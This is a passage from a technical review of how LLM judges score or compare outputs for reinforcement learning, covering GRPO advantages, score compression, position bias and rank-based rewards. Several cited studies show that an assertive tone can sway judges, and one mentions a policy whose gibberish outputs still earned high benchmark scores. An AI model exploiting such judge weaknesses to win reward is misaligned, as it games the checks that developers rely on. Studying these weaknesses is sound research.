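| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The average is about 35% for comparisons and 9% for scores. All three distractors worked about equally well, and the large judges were no harder to distract than the small ones.

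A flip in this experiment isn't necessarily a mistake, because the rewritten answer may have been better. MT-Bench includes writing and roleplay, where tone is part of the quality, and the instructions for the assertive version asked for text that shows deep expertise. Tripathi and colleagues point out that they measured departures from the judge's first verdict, not its accuracy. A neutral rewrite, with new wording but no distractor, would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone.

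Their second experiment avoids this problem by using a criterion that a program can check. Each of 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords, and the judge was to consider only the format. GPT-4 wrote an output that followed all three instructions, then a version of it with a distractor. Both versions met the criterion in full, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two versions identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared them, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and tended to favour the version with the distractor. (The paper doesn't explain why scores averaged over seven probabilities come out identical so often. The judge may have put nearly all its probability on one grade.)

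In a third experiment, one output followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. Without a distractor, both comparisons and absolute scores usually identified the better output. Tripathi and colleagues then made the worse output sound more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse output broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of absolute scores barely changed. This is better evidence for absolute scoring than the flip rates, because a program had determined which output was better.

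The same weakness can distort public rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers from MT-Bench's three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose substantially in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

All four judges date from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues leave for later work whether a judge is harder to distract if it explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Several judges that researchers use for training, such as Writing-Zero's, already write a critique before they score.

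### What GPT-5's tied scores concealed

A judge that ignores style is still of little use if it also misses differences in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge can pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from closely related Llama models, and each response had a stored reference score for quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded each response separately from 0 to 100.

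Landesberg measures success by *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $Q$ is the average reference score of the judge's picks, random picks, or the best responses. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

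This poor result was easy to miss because GPT-5's scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset. But 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts. GPT-5 could distinguish prompts with better responses from prompts with worse ones, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. GRPO ignores differences between prompts, so the correlation that matters for it is the one within prompts, which was only 0.27.

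GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. The reference scores tied in just 16.1% of pairs. Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and had GPT-5 compare the two responses directly, again with a tie as an option:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when the judge picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
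| Accuracy with ties counted as coin flips | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in about 4,190 of these pairs, and the reference scores favoured one response in 3,662 of those. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these 3,662 pairs, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for small differences in quality to 94.1% for large ones. Comparing the responses therefore revealed many differences that its scores did not show. The set includes 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response, which raise the overall figures but would seldom have had tied scores.

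In a stricter test by Landesberg, however, scores worked better than comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 compared all six pairs among four responses, and the response with the best record was chosen. With GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from scores. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%. These samples are small, and the 79.8% is so far above the 21.0% on the main benchmark that the 40 prompts can hardly be typical. Still, ranking a whole set of responses is closer to what training requires than judging isolated pairs, so the gain from comparisons on the 7,000 pairs may not fully carry over.

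Recovery from separate scores was also higher with better judges. On a sample of 500 prompts, it was 69.4% with GPT-5.2, 47.7% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B. Scoring outputs one at a time therefore doesn't necessarily hide most of the differences between them.

### One explanation for both results

A coarse scale could produce both results, even though the two studies seem to point in opposite directions. Suppose a judge's impression of a travel plan is 6.1, which it rounds to a whole number. Either a confident tone or a rest stop for the grandmother might raise the impression to 6.3, but the score would still be 6. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, an increase of 0.2 changes the score in one case out of five. A direct comparison would favour the plan at 6.3 nearly every time. Both rates are the same whether the increase comes from the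 tone or the rest stop.

On this reading, the low flip rates of absolute scores and score compression are the same thing. The rates of ties fit it well:

| | Outputs that meet the criterion equally, in Tripathi and colleagues | Outputs that mostly differ in quality, in Landesberg |
|---|---|---|
| Tied scores | 85–93% | 60% |
| Tied comparisons | 2–7% | 4% |

Judges that score outputs separately often give ties, whether or not the outputs differ, while judges that compare outputs almost never do. A tie is right in the first column and usually wrong in the second. Llama 3.3 70B fits the pattern, with the highest rate of tied scores in the first study (93%) and the lowest recovery of five judges in the second. The studies used different scales and tasks, though, so this is only a hint.

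Rounding can't explain everything, however, because it can turn a difference into a tie but can't reverse an order. Suppose a judge formed the same impressions in both formats. Leaving random noise aside, any pair it got wrong in a comparison would be tied or wrong in its scores too, so the scores could never be right more often than the comparisons. But in the third experiment of Tripathi and colleagues, the scores were right more often once the worse output sounded confident. Seeing a confident output beside a plain one seems to change the judge's opinion of them, not just how precisely it reports that opinion.

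GPT-5's comparisons were also more accurate than we would expect if its scores were just rounded versions of the same judgments. Pairs with tied scores should be closer in quality and harder to judge, yet GPT-5 was right in 78.5% of its comparisons of these pairs, while its scores ranked only 75.2% of the other pairs correctly. In another test, Landesberg averaged five scores per response, which cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If the judge's scores were just rounding off a precise judgment, breaking the ties should have helped more.

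So a coarse scale probably accounts for part of both results, and comparison also makes a judge more responsive to both real faults and style. A low flip rate alone is weak evidence that a judge is discerning. Absolute scores can catch a broken instruction in a confident output, which is stronger evidence, but breaking one of three explicit instructions is a larger fault than the usual difference between two good travel plans.

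### Order and level in paper reviews

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, October 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that judges detect more when they compare. It reports how well language models predict the scores that reviewers gave to ICLR submissions. The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, read only titles and abstracts. In the absolute format, it rated each of 232 papers from 1 to 10. In the relative format, each paper took part in about ten comparisons, and Huang and Zhou converted the results into Elo ratings.

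Absolute ratings and comparisons ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the reviewers' scores were 0.42 and 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. But 97% of the absolute ratings were between 6 and 8, and 87 papers shared the top score. With a pass mark of 6, the absolute ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the comparisons rejected 66.4% of them.

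That looks like a triumph for comparison, but Elo ratings have no natural place on a scale from 1 to 10. Huang and Zhou had stretched them to fill it, which in itself pushed many papers below 6. They therefore ran a control on all 11,513 scored submissions. For each method they moved the pass mark until it rejected 59.5% of the papers, the same share as the reviewers' scores. This leaves the order of the papers unchanged and corrects only the level of the scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

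| Method | Kappa with a pass mark of 6 | Kappa with an adjusted pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Comparison with Elo | 0.076 | 0.079 |

Comparison lost its advantage, and absolute rating did slightly better with about a quarter of the calls. In a separate test on the 232 papers, Huang and Zhou gave both methods the same number of calls by averaging five ratings per paper. The rank correlation for ratings rose to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for comparisons.

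GRPO makes a similar adjustment in every training step, so placing outputs more accurately on the scale doesn't help it. Ranking them more accurately would help, but comparison didn't improve the ranking in this study.

It is doubtful how far this applies to a group of similar plans, because the study's 232 papers ranged from hopeless to excellent and covered different topics. Huang and Zhou also acknowledge that they updated the Elo ratings one comparison at a time, which makes the result depend on the order of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons at once might have done better. Both methods also performed poorly. On the full set of submissions, the best rank correlation was 0.20, while a single human reviewer reached 0.45 with the average of the others.

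Another of their methods had GPT-4o-mini rate five papers at once, each from 1 to 10. Its agreement with reviewers was no better, but its ratings predicted which papers other researchers later cited, even after Huang and Zhou accounted for the reviewers' scores. No other method clearly did so. This result is tentative and needs further testing because the analysis included only 126 papers.

### Asking the same judge twice

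A judge that can detect small differences should also give the same verdict when it is shown the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of good responses that were deliberately close in quality, and repeated each pair 50 times per judge. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three in ten pairs, but on eight of the 29, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against its majority.

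Setting the judge's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict also helps, but it took 11 verdicts on average for the majority to match that of all 50 with 95% probability. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

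Yagubyan finds it suspicious that the judges picked winners at all, because when they scored the same responses separately, 50 times each, the average gap between the two was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, on a scale from 1 to 10. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice amplifies differences that don't exist. Landesberg's results suggest that the scores may instead have hidden real differences. Yagubyan had no independent measure of which response was better, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

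Absolute scores were also unstable. About 45% of their variance came from asking the same judge the same question again, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If two answers are scored once each and get an 8 and a 9, that is very weak evidence that one is better. Part of the other 55% probably reflects differences between questions, which GRPO discards, so noise may make up more than half of the variance within a group. ArenaRL's measurement on a single prompt is consistent with this.

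Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first response in 21 of 29 pairs. This may not be position bias, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all of those responses and judges sometimes favour responses from their own model.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the effect of order on a larger scale. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had thirteen judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which makes the set resemble a group in GRPO. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflicted, for five of the thirteen:

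| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

These conflicts come from random variation in the judges' verdicts as well as position bias. Even the most consistent judge contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs when one model had written all the answers. People weren't obviously more consistent, with conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so these figures include disagreement between individuals.

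Part of the problem is that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, conflicts fell by 16.1%. This supports Hu and colleagues' case for unified criteria, although they criticise the pairwise comparisons used here. A fixed standard seems to help judges in both absolute and relative evaluation.

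### When scores and comparisons disagree

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o, with scores from 1 to 5. The paper counted a conflict if the output with the higher score didn't win the comparison, or if two outputs had equal scores but the comparison picked a winner. Such conflicts should be rare if the two formats measure the same thing with different precision.

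Wang and colleagues think that coarse scores lose information. Suppose a judge gives one output a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5. Another output has a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. Reporting the most likely score gives both a 4, while averaging over the probabilities gives 4.4 and 3.9. TrustJudge uses this average and extends the scale to 100 points. Conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

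Finer scores produce fewer ties, and a tie counts as a conflict when the direct comparison picks a winner, so some of this improvement follows from the definition and doesn't show that the new distinctions are correct. Wang and colleagues also checked accuracy against reference scores that people had reviewed. On the 100-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference in 54.5% of cases for Llama and 55.6% for GPT-4o. Finer scores therefore seem to recover a little real information, but *TrustJudge* doesn't test whether they are also more affected by a confident tone.

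A judge's scores and pairwise comparisons disagree much more often when the outputs are similar. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of pairs when the answers came from different models, but on only 41.5% when they came from the same model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Tied scores may explain much of this. Still, switching between scores and comparisons will change much of what a policy learns from the same judge.

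### Cycles and cheap mistakes

Comparisons can also contradict one another. In a separate test on older Llama 3 judges, Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases where a judge preferred $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ but didn't prefer $A$ to $C$. This intransitivity occurred in 10.8% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Listwise ranking was also inconsistent. When the researchers replaced one of three ranked responses, the judges reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

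Many such contradictions involve ties. In one common pattern, the judge calls $A$ and $B$ equal and $B$ and $C$ equal, but prefers $A$ to $C$. Wang and colleagues used a baseline that recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the two responses. They found contradictions of any kind in 7.2% of sets of four responses with Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7% with GPT-4o. Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders instead lowered the rates to 1.9% and 2.8%.

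The pattern with ties may not be a fault. If $A$ is slightly better than $B$ and $B$ is slightly better than $C$, the judge may miss both small gaps but still detect the larger one between $A$ and $C$. Brocai and Becker (2026) make this point in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, as part of a broader argument that most inconsistencies occur when the two items in a pair are nearly equal and do little damage to a ranking.

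They start from the Bradley–Terry model. When two texts differ in strength by $\Delta$, the stronger one's probability of winning, $\sigma(\Delta)$, is $e^{\Delta}$ times the weaker one's, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so

$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the strengths fit the verdicts, by the gap between the two texts' strengths. If the gap is 0.1, both outcomes were nearly equally likely, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by 0.1. If the gap is 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and a reversal changes it by 3, but the usual measures of consistency count both reversals the same.

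Brocai and Becker tested this on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty and 200 student essays with human grades. On pairs of school texts, Google's small Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict whichever text came first only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the rankings from their comparisons were about equally good, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking. Across six judges and both sets of texts, the accuracy of a judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality, but only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. No judge produced a measurable share of outright cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and nearly all the intransitivity came from ties.

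This is a good reason not to dismiss pairwise judges for often contradicting themselves, but it is less reassuring for a training run. A collection of 200 essays contains many pairs that are far apart in quality, and those pairs keep the overall ranking stable, but eight plans from a well-trained policy may contain none. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as the texts become more alike. Under ArenaRL's evenly spaced rewards, swapping the best two plans in a group of eight lowers the better one's advantage by 0.44, whether the real difference between them is large or tiny.

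What matters then is why the judge reverses itself. If it picks at random between two equal plans, each wins half the time, and the errors cancel out over many training steps. If it picks the more confident plan, the errors all push the policy in the same direction. A judge of the second kind can look more reliable, because a steady preference for confidence gives the same verdict every time. (Cycles can also arise when plans are good in different ways, which makes them a question about criteria more than about eyesight.)

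### An experiment that would decide between the formats

The results that favour each format come from different generations of judges. The evidence on distractors comes from four 2024 models, and Tripathi and colleagues tested intransitivity on even older ones. *TrustJudge* used mostly judges from 2024 or earlier. The main results on paper reviews come from GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* used that model and the somewhat newer GPT-4.1-mini. Landesberg's evidence that comparison recovers hidden differences comes from GPT-5. Brocai and Becker also used newer models, but small ones. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore reflect differences between judges rather than formats.

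A decisive experiment would vary quality and style separately. Researchers could take good travel plans from one policy and add a small fault to half of them, such as a ten-minute connection too tight for someone who walks slowly. They would then rewrite half of each set in a more confident tone and the other half in neutral wording. The same current judge would evaluate all the plans using a coarse scale, a fine scale, an average of several scores, and direct comparison. Each method should use the same amount of compute, since the paper reviews show that a few extra scores can cancel an advantage of comparison.

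For each method, the experiment would need to measure how often the judge prefers the plan without the fault and how often a confident tone changes its verdict on equally good plans. If coarse scales explain the robustness of absolute scores, both rates should rise as the scale becomes finer, until the scores behave much like comparisons. If the judge catches more faults on the finer scale and still ignores tone, absolute scoring has a real advantage. Comparison would have the stronger case if it caught many more faults than the finest scale did while tone changed its verdicts equally often.

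## What is lost when only differences between outputs are recorded?

Information that the training algorithm discards can't improve the policy, even if the judge grades perfectly. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes for four travel plans scored between 0 and 1.

| Rewards for the four plans | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
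| Evenly spaced ranks of 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Scores of 0.20, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 | −1.73, 0.50, 0.58, 0.65 |

GRPO discards the overall level of quality whether the judge scores or ranks the outputs, and ranking also discards how far apart they are. In the last row, where one plan fails badly, scoring gives all three good plans positive advantages. With ranking, the plan that scored 0.82 would get an advantage of −0.45 instead of +0.50, so training would discourage a good plan because two others were slightly better.

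GRPO doesn't preserve large gaps very well either. If the failed plan had scored 0.70 instead of 0.20, its advantage would be −1.69 instead of −1.73. The lowest possible advantage in a group of $G$ is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 for a group of four. The advantages therefore show that one plan scored lower than the others but give little indication of how much lower. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, only the sign of the difference remains. The higher-scoring plan gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.9.

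### When the gaps are mostly noise

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise. If the plans that scored from 0.80 to 0.86 are equally good, the highest-scoring one gets +1.34 by luck, about twice as much as the best plan in the group that contains a real failure. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the lucky plan would get +0.03, the best plan in the other group +0.18, and the failed plan −0.48.

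*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the damage. For a given prompt, the expected squared error of the update is at least

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{RV} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s \rVert^2\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $RV$ is the variance of the rewards for that prompt, and $s$ describes how an output's log-probability responds to changes in the policy's parameters. If the standard deviation of the rewards halves while the noise stays the same, the bound becomes four times as large. Offsetting that would take four times as many outputs.

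An obvious remedy is to leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on tasks without checkable answers, using a Bradley–Terry reward model. The policy trained without the division won more comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and gave more varied responses. According to the paper, the division makes little difference when rewards are exact and sparse.

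Leaving out the division also changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works this out for large groups with pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, GRPO gives a small improvement in $p$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

while Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, weights all improvements equally. GRPO's weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$, so a small gain on a nearly impossible prompt counts five times as much as the same gain on a medium one. Something similar happens with graded rewards. A travel request with four nearly identical plans influences the policy about as much as one where a plan leaves the traveller stranded.

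Scores can show that a group contains almost nothing to learn from. Ranks lose this information unless the judge may declare ties or the system skips such groups, because a full set of ranks has the same spread in every group. The best of four plans is always 0.5 above the mean, however similar the plans are, so removing the division by the spread no longer helps.

### Ranks in place of scores

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gaps between a reward model's scores are often unreliable, which would also be a reason to discard them on purpose. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred output's score rises further above the other's, so training always pushes the two scores further apart, and nothing in the loss limits how far.

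Suppose such a model gives four plans scores of 1, 2, 3 and 30. The outlier raises the mean to 9, and the advantages are −0.66, −0.58, −0.49 and +1.73. The three ordinary plans get nearly the same penalty even if they differ considerably in quality. Using ranks would space the four plans evenly again, which is an improvement if the 30 came from an overconfident reward model but loses information if that plan was far better than the rest.

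Niu and colleagues also prove that rewards based on ranks have a variance of at most 0.25. This bound matters less for GRPO, which already rescales every group's rewards to a variance of 1. Ranks instead change the spacing of the rewards within the group.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), has two versions. The pure version, meant for tasks without a checkable answer, uses the same evenly spaced rewards as ArenaRL. The hybrid version, meant for tasks with a checkable answer, adds a small bonus for rank to the verifiable reward $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

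$$R_i = c_i + 0.1 \tanh\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i} - 1\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's rank, from 1 for the best to $r_{\max}$ for the worst. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the bonus stays below 0.1 and a wrong answer cannot earn more than a correct one. In a group of four, the bonuses are about 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0.

If all four answers are correct, plain GRPO provides no learning signal, because their rewards are equal. The bonuses make the rewards differ, but GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which inflates them into advantages of +1.23, +0.63, −0.51 and −1.35. Training would make a correct answer less likely just because it came last in a strong group.

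RLRR therefore keeps a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above +0.001. The four correct answers now get advantages of +1.23, +0.63, −0.001 and −0.001. If all four were wrong, they would get +0.001, +0.001, −0.51 and −1.35.

These limits restore some of the information about absolute quality that GRPO discards, since training now encourages a group of correct answers on the whole and discourages a group of wrong ones. But they require a way to check whether an answer is correct. Essays have no such check, so a good essay that ranks last in a strong group still gets the full penalty. A pass mark from a rubric could replace the check if developers trusted the judge to apply it.

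### How RLRR performed

Niu and colleagues trained a model to read four answers at once and put them in order. For verifiable tasks, the system then re-sorts the answers. Correct ones come first, shorter ones come before longer ones in steps of 2,048 tokens, and the ranking model's preference settles the rest. They tested RLRR on two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. DAPO, one of the baselines, is a variant of GRPO that filters out groups in which every answer gets the same reward. These are average scores over eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle:

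| Training | Maths, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 53.7 | 11.7 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RLRR, correctness plus ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The version that keeps correctness in the reward was clearly better in three of the four columns and about equal in the fourth. With the larger model, ranks alone did slightly worse than DAPO, possibly because ranks discard the size of the gaps between answers. If three of four answers are correct, evenly spaced ranks give the third correct answer an advantage of −0.45 before any limit applies, whereas the hybrid reward gives it +0.50.

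A control experiment in the appendix suggests that the ranking itself contributed fairly little. Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers randomly within each set. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3, random ordering 37.5 and the trained ranking model 38.0. Random ordering therefore achieved about 70% of the ranking model's gain over GRPO without any information about which correct answer was better.

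The limits on penalties may explain much of that. In a group of correct answers, a random order reinforces some and hardly penalises the others, so the policy still moves towards correct answers. If so, the main benefit comes from knowing that the whole group succeeded, which is absolute information. The results with larger groups, which are less often all right or all wrong, also fit this explanation. RLRR led GRPO by a point with groups of eight, but both averaged 55.4 with groups of 16.

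Niu and colleagues also tried measuring advantages from a fixed point, but accuracy dropped considerably and training became less stable in its later stages. In contrast, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* reports that a fixed point did much better than the group's mean on school mathematics. Both experiments used problems with known answers, so neither shows whether a fixed point would work better for essays or travel plans.

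The writing experiment is a cleaner test of what happens when a system discards the gaps. Niu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with two existing reward models, using either their raw scores or the ranks that those scores imply. The results are on WritingBench:

| Source of the reward | Raw scores | Ranks from the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |

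The model scored 70.90 before reinforcement learning. Discarding the gaps between these reward models' scores helped a little, which suggests that the gaps contained more noise than information.

The trained ranking model did much better, at 81.33, but it differs from Skywork and URM in both training data and format, so we can't tell how much of the extra improvement came from reading several texts together. A single critic model also graded all the texts. WritingBench had given a high score to a policy that sometimes wrote gibberish in Jia and colleagues' experiment, so human judgments would have made these results more convincing.

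### Fitting a reward model to scores or to their differences

Developers face the same choice earlier, when they fit a reward model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where every output already has a numeric score. Absolute regression trains the model to predict each score, while difference regression trains it to predict the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt.

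They assume that the average score for output $a$ on prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)$$

Here $f$ depends on the output, while $b$ is an offset shared by every output for the same prompt. For example, graders who love Rome might give every plan for Rome two extra points. Subtracting one plan's score from another's removes the offset, as does subtracting the group's mean in GRPO. This doesn't hurt the policy, because the best plan for Rome is the same with or without the extra points. But a model trained by regression on absolute scores has to account for the offset. Suppose nearly all the plans for Rome use trains and nearly all the plans for rural Norway use cars. A model that can't represent the graders' preference for Rome may learn to score plans higher for using trains.

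But if there is no offset and trains really do make plans better, absolute regression can learn this by comparing scores across the two destinations. Difference regression can learn it only from the rare pairs of plans for the same trip in which one uses a train and the other a car, so its estimate may be much noisier.

Lee and colleagues prove bounds on the error of absolute regression and difference regression. When the developer chooses from a finite list of candidate reward models, the bounds favour difference regression. For linear reward models, which add up weighted features of an output, neither method is always better. In the bound for absolute regression, the offset adds an error that more data can't remove. The bound for difference regression doesn't include this error, but it grows when outputs for the same prompt seldom differ in the features that matter.

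They illustrate the tradeoff with simulated data on 200 prompts with eight outputs each. Each prompt favours one of two kinds of output, and the other kind appears with a fixed probability. The offset is measured against the true variation in quality, so an offset of 1 is as large as that variation. *Regret* is the reward lost by choosing the model's favourite output instead of the best one. The table gives the regret of absolute regression minus that of difference regression, so positive numbers favour differences:

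| Chance of the rarer kind | No offset | Offset of 0.25 | Offset of 0.5 | Offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

When the rarer kind of output appeared 2% of the time, differences between outputs to the same prompt contained only about 8% of the true variation in quality. Even so, absolute regression had only a tiny advantage, and an offset a quarter as large as the true variation cancelled it. Absolute regression did much better only when the rarer kind never appeared, because difference regression then had nothing to learn from.

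Developers may not need to know in advance which case they are in. Lee and colleagues also minimised a weighted mixture of the two losses and chose the weight by testing on held-out prompts. The mixture performed nearly as well as the better method wherever both kinds of output appeared.

They then tested real text by collecting 1,000 prompts, having a small Llama model write 1,000 responses to each, and treating the scores of three existing reward models as the truth. On 800 of the prompts, they fitted linear models to the language model's internal representations of the responses. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, difference regression had lower regret for all three reward models. With 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

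The largest reduction came with scores from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on absolute ratings, so differences are useful for more than cancelling the arbitrary offsets that a Bradley–Terry loss leaves behind. But 64 responses per prompt is far more than the handful that InstructGPT's labelers ranked. A large reward model might also learn the offset from the prompt itself, which a linear model can do only to a limited extent.

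The reward models guided a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. The search solved 16 problems with a model trained on preferences and 15 with one trained on scores. With a slightly more complex model, the results were 13 and 10. These differences are small and each comes from a single search run, so they are very weak evidence about which kind of training works better.

### Raters who use the scale differently

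Human scores raise another problem, because one rater's 7 may be another's 5. A common response is to keep only each rater's ranking. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this throws away useful information even when nothing is known about how the raters use the scale.

In their simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither rater compares anything, so a method based on rankings can only guess and is right half the time. Their method usually picks the item with the higher score, but not always. If the scores differ by $d$, it picks that item with probability

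$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(d) = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

Suppose one travel plan deserves a 7 and another a 5, and one rater is accurate while the other adds three points to everything. If the lenient rater gets the better plan, it scores 10 and the worse plan scores 5. If the lenient rater gets the worse plan, it scores 8 and the better plan scores 7. Always choosing the higher score is therefore right in one case out of two, no better than a guess. But the higher score leads by five points when it is right and by one point when it is wrong. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher score more often when the lead is larger, and is right about 58% of the time.

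The rule beats guessing for any pair of rating scales, as long as each rater gives better items higher scores. It needs some randomness, because provably no deterministic rule can make the same guarantee. Comparing two items' average scores can't guarantee this either, even with many raters. The result also extends to longer lists in which each rater scores two items, so that rankings do contain some information. If every true order is equally likely, a method that uses the scores still beats any method that uses only the rankings.

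However, the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy when both raters are accurate. Always choosing the higher score is then right every time, but in Wang and Shah's simulation, the randomised rule was right only about 62% of the time, using the setting that performed best with one biased rater. With the biased rater, it was right about 55% of the time.

The theorem is a good answer to the claim that scores are worthless when raters differ, but it matters less for training with an AI judge. One judge usually scores the whole group, so its leniency cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The theorem matters more for human labels from many people, but its assumption that scores and rankings agree may fail there. Wang and Shah themselves warn about crowdsourced tasks in which workers spend little time on each question.

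### When people rate and compare the same texts

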